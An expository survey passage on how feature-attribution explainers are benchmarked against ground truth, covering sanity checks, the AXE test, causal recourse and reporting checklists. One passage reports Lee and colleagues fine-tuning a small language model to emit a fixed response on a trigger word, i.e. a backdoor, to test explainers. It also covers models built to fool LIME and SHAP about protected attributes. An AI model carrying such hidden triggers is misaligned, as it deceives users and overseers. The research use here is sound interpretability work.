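Hand-built networks are most useful for finding faults in software. In one of these networks, some features have no effect on the predicted probabilities, yet DeepLIFT attributed so much of the prediction to them that its average error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular library of explainers, which applied a normalization step to the probabilities instead of to the scores from which the network computes them. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Because the researchers knew what the network computed, they could rule it out as the source of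 the error.

### Data that force a model to use a feature

Another remedy is to keep the trained model but design the data so that the model can't be accurate without certain features. If there is a limit to how accurate any classifier can be without a feature, a model that exceeds that limit must use the feature.

In the running example, the best accuracy without E is 75%, so a model that is right 80% of the time must use E. An expected squared error below 0.090 proves that a model uses C, because no model that ignores C does better than that, but accuracy can't prove this. These bounds don't show how much the model uses a feature, or that it ignores the other features.

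*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* relies on this kind of argument. Its six shape classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images have different backgrounds from the training images. A classifier that used only the backgrounds would be right about one time in six, but the four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must use pixels from the shapes. The paper goes further and assumes that the networks use the regions marked in the ground truth, which cover each whole shape.

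Even if that assumption is correct, the benchmark can't detect an explainer that ignores the model. Like the edge detector that did well on XAI-TRIS, a program that outlined each shape would get a high score for any network. It would give the same explanation whatever the network computed, as does the explainer that always credits C.

Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds. In an unbalanced version of the data, certain backgrounds appeared more often with certain shapes, so a network could use the background as a shortcut. The same explainers put about 95% of the credit inside the shape for a convolutional network trained on balanced data, but about 50% for one trained on the unbalanced data. The second network had probably learned to use the backgrounds, in which case crediting them was correct.

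The result for a vision transformer, a different type of image network, is harder to interpret. Even with balanced backgrounds, only about 70% of the credit fell inside the shape. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer attends to irrelevant parts of the image. The explainers may also work less well on transformers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The transformer's accuracy was about 82%, so it may have learned something other than the intended rule.

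Training can also give a model a known behavior. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then measured how much of the credit for that response went to the trigger word. They tested two versions, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks:

| Explainer | Standard version | More reliable version |
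|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The explainers rank in the same order in both columns, but feature ablation, which deletes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, goes from almost complete failure to a perfect score when only the model changes. Someone who tested only the standard version might have blamed the explainer.

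### Interventions on the trained model

A third approach, used by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, takes the ground truth from interventions on the trained model. Each of their time series records the distance from the center to every point on a bird's outline. To remove a wing from a series, they remove it from the picture and trace the outline again.

This removes the ambiguity about the model. If the model has learned to ignore wings, removing them doesn't change its output, so their ground-truth importance is zero. An explainer that always marks wings as important then gets a low score.

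The reference depends on which changes the researchers make, and changing one feature at a time can miss features when either alone is enough to produce the output. For the rule "C or E" at C = 1, E = 1, changing either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so this method gives both zero importance. An explainer that reports the features' interventional Shapley values, 0.175 each, describes the model correctly but fails when tested against this reference.

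An explainer can also fail because it defines importance differently from the reference. For the score 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ at the input (0.2, 0.8), lowering each feature by 0.01 shows that x₁ has twice the effect of x₂. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, gives x₂ twice the credit of x₁, because x₂ is four times as far from zero. Both results are correct under their own definitions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use steps of 0.01 on their tabular data, where Integrated Gradients got a similarity of only 0.64 out of 1. This difference in definition may account for much of the gap.

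How well an explainer scores also depends on the measure of agreement. On the bird silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity to the ground truth, 0.29, but the best score for separating relevant from irrelevant pixels, 0.93. LIME divides the image into segments, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but it was poor at distributing credit among the bird's parts.

The larger problem is that interventions can create inputs unlike any the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by building on FunnyBirds, an image dataset whose training images include birds with missing parts. The problem remains with ordinary photographs, because datasets of them don't include matching images of the same bird without its wing.

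*AttributionLab* measured how much unfamiliar inputs can distort a test. It made a second version of its color-counting network that behaves unpredictably when it meets a color outside the planned set. It then ranked explainers by three common tests that alter pixels, and compared each ranking with the one based on the known ground truth. The table shows the rank correlations:

| Test | Normal network | Network with unpredictable responses |
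|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N changes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in the output matches the pixels' total credit. With the unpredictable network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. Even with the normal network, the two rankings agreed only moderately, so unfamiliar colors were not the only problem.

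### Tests without a ground truth

The simplest way to catch an explainer that always credits C is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two sanity checks of this kind in 2018. One replaces a network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that many explainers produced nearly the same picture of a handwritten 0 for a properly trained network as for one trained on random labels, whose predictions were no better than chance.

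Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these failures may come from the tasks rather than the explainers. Handwritten digits show how this could happen. An explainer that multiplies each pixel by its gradient assigns zero to every blank pixel, whatever the network does, so the digit's outline appears in every map, even if the values inside it change a great deal. *The Blame Problem* adds that a network can learn something useful even from corrupted labels, in which case its explanations need not change completely.

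Passing the check is also weak evidence. An explainer could credit E for the model that outputs C, and C for the model that outputs E. Its answer would change every time the model changed, but it would always be wrong.

Some measures that don't use a ground truth give good scores to even the crudest explainers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tested a map that scores one pixel 0, another 1, and all the rest 0.5. This map depends on neither the image nor the network, but it scored about as well as real explainers on two published measures. One of them, average drop, multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. An image at half brightness is still easy to recognize, so the confidence falls only a little.

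Rawal and colleagues take a different approach in a test called AXE, which asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. For each input, AXE keeps only the top n features in the explanation.
2. It finds the k most similar examples in the dataset, judged by those features alone.
3. It uses the model's outputs for these neighbors to predict its output for the original input.
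4. The score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset.

AXE uses only real examples, so it avoids unfamiliar inputs. For the model that outputs E, an explanation that names E scores 1, while one that names C scores about 0.7, because C and E match for 70% of patients. AXE therefore detects the broken explainer on this model.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that decided credit or criminal justice cases by sex or race but were built to make LIME or SHAP report that a harmless feature mattered most. In all ten cases, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named a harmless feature. A measure based on perturbing the important features failed in three cases, and one based on perturbing the unimportant features failed in seven. These models suit AXE well, though, because each bases its decisions on a single feature, which is enough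 to predict nearly every output.

AXE also scores the four conflicting explanations for the diabetes patient. SHAP got 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. But Rawal and colleagues used only five neighbors here, so SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients seems to come from a single neighbor.

AXE's main weakness is that a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. Suppose a model outputs the majority vote of three independent fair coins, and the dataset also contains a column that records the majority. The model doesn't read this column. Any one coin predicts the model's output 75% of the time, but the unused column predicts it every time. With n = 1, AXE therefore scores an explanation that names the unused column higher than one that names any feature the model uses. AXE can also underrate an explanation that names a suppressor, which may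 reverse a model's decision but predict its output no better than chance on its own.

### Measuring the two sources separately

*Saliency-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for image explainers, separates two questions: whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and whether it aligns with a ground truth. With synthetic data and a small number of features, we can measure both on the same scale. Write e for the explainer's scores, t for the correct scores for the trained model, and r for the scores of the reference classifier. Then

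e − r = (e − t) + (t − r)

The first difference on the right is the explainer's error, and the second is the gap between the model and the reference. All three sets of scores must use the same definition of importance and the same background data. The table applies this to the model that outputs E, with interventional Shapley values as the definition and the causal classifier as the reference. Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences for C and E:

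| Explainer | Distance from the reference | Explainer's error | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Always credits C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual benchmark reports only the distance from the reference, and here it ranks the explainers in exactly the wrong order. The conditional form does better than the interventional form because its error happens to point towards the reference. For the broken explainer, the two differences cancel completely. (If we chose the conditional form as the definition instead, it would have no error.)

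To find t, we can compute the Shapley values exactly by running the model on every combination of present and absent features. With ten features and 100 background patients, this takes 102,400 outputs for each explanation, which is easy for most models. Each additional feature doubles the work, so exact computation is impossible for individual pixels but feasible for larger parts of an image. The FunnyBirds images have six parts, which gives 64 combinations. Testing them all would also show when the model can use one part if another is missing.

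We can also bound the model's gap without computing any Shapley values. The interventional form uses the model's outputs only for the patient being explained, the background patients, and mixtures of the two. If the model and the reference differ by at most δ on all these inputs, each average v(S) differs by at most δ. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such averages, so no feature's Shapley value can differ by more than 2δ. When δ is small, most of a large distance from the reference must come from the explainer. The check needs to cover the mixtures as well as real patients, because the mixtures may include combinations that never occur in the data.

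When a model has too many inputs for a full check, a partial check is to run the explainer on both the designer's labelling rule and the trained model, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* does. If the explanations score well on the rule but poorly on the trained model, the explainer is less likely to be at fault. It still could be, since it may work on a simple formula and fail on a large network.

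## Which reference fits which question

A gap between a trained model and a reference matters only if the reference answers the question someone is asking. Staff at the clinic in the running example could ask at least four questions about exposure (C), infection (Y) and the test result (E), and each one needs a different reference:

| Question | Reference | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
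| What does the deployed model respond to? | the trained model | only E, if the model outputs E |
| Which features carry information about infection? | the Bayes posterior under a stated distribution | both C and E |
| What could we change to prevent infections? | the causal structure | C |
| Which features may mislead us at another clinic? | a stated set of shifts | E if the tests there may be worse, C if another variant may be spreading |

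One person can ask more than one of these questions. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes contesting a decision from finding out how to get a better one. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what the model actually based it on, even if that includes a spurious link to the applicant's country of origin. The same applicant needs advice based on how the world works to plan what to do next.

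### Loan defaults and leukemia genes

Of the two case studies by Chen and colleagues, one addresses a question about a model and the other a question about the data. Interventional Shapley values did better at lowering a loan model's predicted risk, and conditional values did better at finding the 40 genes behind a simulated drug response. The loan test used data from the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub and measured only the model's output. One of the features was age, which no applicant can set to the average.

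In the gene study, Chen and colleagues first fitted a Lasso model, a sparse model that drops correlated genes, to measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia. They then replaced it with Elastic Net, a linear method that spreads weight among correlated genes. Interventional values for the Elastic Net model worked about as well as conditional values for the Lasso model. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

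This suggests that the conditional form was compensating for genes that Lasso had dropped. With enough data, the best predictor would give the 40 genes equal weights and the others none. The interventional form would then credit exactly those 40 genes, while the conditional form would also credit genes that correlate with them. Conditional values can therefore help a biologist shortlist genes from an imperfect model, but they don't identify causes.

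For models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey now recommend using interventional values by default and discussing conditional values when features have a structural relationship, such as one column being computed from another. Haufe and colleagues argue that describing a model isn't enough even to check it, because a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute that acts only as a suppressor.

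### Different kinds of information about the label

The question "Which features carry information about the label?" is still ambiguous. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all, whether it adds information beyond all the others, or whether a particular group of others could replace it. According to the paper, no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

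In the running example, we can measure how much each feature lowers the squared error of the best prediction:

| Feature | On its own | When the other feature is already known |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| E | 0.160 | 0.107 |

Asking about exposure is useful if the clinic has no test, but adds little if it has one. If we measure usefulness by counting mistakes instead, exposure adds nothing once the test result is known. A suppressor, by contrast, has no value on its own but may add a lot in combination with other features.

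A score can also describe the model correctly but mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two features were almost identical and had nothing to do with the target. A linear model that explained 99.7% of the variance nevertheless included 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two terms cancel in the unshuffled data, but shuffling one feature breaks the cancellation and raises the error, so permutation importance gave both features positive scores. Removing a feature and refitting the model avoids this problem.

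A feature can also score zero even though it affects the target. If it affects only how widely the target varies, and not its average, the model with the lowest squared error ignores it.

### Advice that changes the decision but not the outcome

A bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant what to change in order to get one. Researchers call this advice algorithmic recourse. The simplest version is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the applicant's features that would reverse the decision.

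Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a score of $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would give a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 as enough to reach the required $225,000. Suppose, though, that people save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to the balance, and the score would reach $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. The raise in the counterfactual explanation is two and a half times as large as necessary because the explanation doesn't account for how changing one feature affects the others. In other cases these side effects lower the score, and the recommended change doesn't reverse the decision.

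Taking these side effects into account gives better advice on getting the loan, but not necessarily on repaying it. Suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative the day before applying. This raises the balance to $30,000 and the bank approves the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay it and now has another debt. A high balance may predict repayment because it reflects steady saving, and borrowing money doesn't make the applicant a steadier saver.

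König and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulations, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In one dataset, an employer's model predicts programming skill from causes, such as a degree, and from effects, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, which accounts for side effects, always recommended improving the GitHub profile, for example by adding more commits (recorded code changes). The original model then accepted the applicants, but almost none had become qualified. Results were similar in the two other datasets where applicants could manipulate an effect of the label.

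Their own method searches for the action that takes the least effort and is likely to change the outcome itself, so it only recommends changes to causes of the label. It recommended getting a degree or work experience, which takes more effort but improves applicants' skills. Other models trained on the same data usually accepted applicants who followed these recommendations too.

The original model can also recognize such improvements, provided that no hidden variable affects both the features and the label. Acting on the causes then leaves the probability of the label given the features unchanged, so the Bayes posterior remains correct. Suppose an action leads to the desired outcome with probability γ in some group, and the model accepts people whose predicted probability exceeds t. The average prediction after the action is γ. Accepted people have predictions of at most 1 and rejected people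 of at most t, so if a share η is accepted,

γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and therefore η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the group.

### What an adviser needs to know

A causal graph shows which features affect which others, but not exactly what an action will do for one person. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without knowing the true structural equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action affecting other features will reverse the model's decision. No amount of data, even from randomized experiments, can replace this knowledge.

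The running example shows why. Take a patient who was exposed and infected, and ask whether avoiding exposure would have prevented the infection. Here are two mechanisms that could have produced the data:

- Chance decides whether a person's infection status copies their exposure or reverses it. This patient's status copied it, so without exposure the patient would certainly have stayed healthy.
- Chance decides separately what would happen to the person with exposure and without it. This patient would still have had a 25% risk without exposure.

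Under both mechanisms, 75% of exposed people and 25% of unexposed people become infected, whether they choose their exposure or an experimenter assigns it. We can't use data to tell the mechanisms apart, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without exposure.

When only the causal graph is known and there is no hidden confounding, an adviser can still estimate the average effect of an action on similar people. Karimi and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applications with seven variables, including income, savings and education. When the bank's model was a linear logistic regression, advice based on linear structural equations reversed the decision 19% of the time, and advice based on a single, more flexible set of equations did so 41% of the time. Averaging over many possible sets of equations raised the rate to 100%. Advice based on only the graph and average effects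 reversed the decision 93% to 94% of the time, but required changes 40% to 50% larger than either method that used a single set of equations.

The failures depended heavily on the bank's model. When it was a random forest, even advice based on a single set of equations worked more than 90% of the time. In all these tests, "worked" means that the model changed its decision. The experiment didn't simulate repayment, so it can't show whether the advice would have made anyone a safer borrower.

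### When many people follow the advice

Predicting which features will fail requires specifying what might change, such as people acting on the explanations. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an organization retrains its model after applicants have followed advice from the model's explanations. If many applicants use a tool that adds GitHub commits automatically, commits stop indicating skill, and the retrained model may reject people who followed the earlier advice.

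Suppose the clinic refuses entry to visitors with a positive test, and every refused visitor alters the report to say "negative". The clinic then retrains its model on data drawn half from the original visitors and half from refused visitors with altered reports. Among people with negative reports, 84% of the exposed and 37% of the unexposed are now infected. The Bayes classifier changes from "E" to "C or E". The new classifier still refuses exposed visitors who altered their reports, but it also refuses exposed visitors with genuine negative results, whom the old model admitted.

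König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid if the action a person took doesn't help predict the outcome once their new features are known. Changing an effect of the label can break this condition. Advice that changes only causes can also break it if effects of the label influenced who received the advice, because the action then carries information from the person's old features. König and colleagues recommend advice that involves only causal variables.

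### Choosing the question before the method

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers usually invent an explainer first and look for uses afterwards. The April 2026 version of their paper proposes a process that starts with the users:

1. Find out what information users and other stakeholders need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and precisely defined problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
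4. Analyze mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on benchmarks with a suitable ground truth.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Under this process, a benchmark designer would choose the reference in the second step, before seeing how any explainer scores on it. Haufe and colleagues illustrate the first step with three people. A regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring, a doctor wants to know whether a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer wants to find unused features to remove. They conclude that no current method can serve all three.

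They also acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users meant, so they suggest developing definitions with panels from several disciplines. They acknowledge too that benchmarks can reveal failures but can't cover every real situation.

The process also limits when the statistical association property, proposed by the same authors, applies. The developer needs to see any suppressor that the model uses, so the second step would have to produce a different requirement for that purpose.

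### Scoring explanations by the decisions they improve

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging explanations by whether people make better decisions with them. An evaluator specifies the possible actions, the unknown state of the world and the payoff for each combination, then calculates three quantities:

- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the features, compared with knowing only how common each state is.
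- The human-complementary value is how much of that gain people's existing decisions leave unused.
- The behavioral value is how much people actually improve when they get the explanation.

In the clinic, always guessing the same label is right 50% of the time and the Bayes classifier is right 90% of the time, so the theoretical value for diagnosis is 40 percentage points. If the staff diagnose by exposure, they are right 75% of the time and could gain another 15 points. If they already follow the test, even a perfectly faithful explanation won't improve their diagnoses.

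Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation can help people only because they don't use that information perfectly.

In one reanalyzed experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME rated as important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is correct. In an experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive, none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than 2 points. The reanalysis found that these explanations offered little information that people weren't already using.

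This approach suits a hospital deciding whether to show explanations to its doctors. It needs more information when the decision is how to change an outcome, because the unknown state must then include what would happen to the patient under each treatment. Medical records show only what happened under the treatment the patient received.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It covers the model and the output being explained, the features, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the sampling method, the explainer's mathematical properties, approximation error, sanity checks, faithfulness measures and known weaknesses. Their example credit-risk report specifies interventional values with 1,000 background records and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

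An evaluation against an ideal classifier also needs to state the question, the reference, the distribution and loss that define it, and how far the model is from it. Here is such a report for a model that ignores C and gives a probability of infection of 0.9 when E = 1 and 0.1 when E = 0:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which features carry information about infection at this clinic? |
| Reference | Bayes posterior, explained as a probability |
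| Distribution | half of patients exposed; Y matches C 75% of the time; E matches Y 90% of the time |
| Loss | squared error |
| Features | C and E, each recorded once |
| Absent features | drawn from the same patients, independently of the features present (interventional) |
| Input explained | C = 1, E = 1 |
| Correct scores for the reference | C 0.107, E 0.357 |
| Correct scores for the model | C 0, E 0.400 |
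| Gap between model and reference | 0.107 + 0.043 = 0.150 |

An explainer that computes the interventional values exactly is 0.150 from the reference, entirely because of the model. An explainer that computes conditional values scores C at 0.08 and E at 0.32. These scores are only 0.064 from the reference but 0.16 from the correct scores for the model. A report that left out the last two rows would make the second explainer look better than the first at describing this model.

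If the clinic instead asked how to prevent infections, the reference would be the causal classifier's probability, with scores of 0.25 for C and 0 for E. The gap for the same model would rise to 0.65. The report would also need to include the causal graph and the assumption that no hidden variable, such as the unrecorded gene, affects both exposure and infection.
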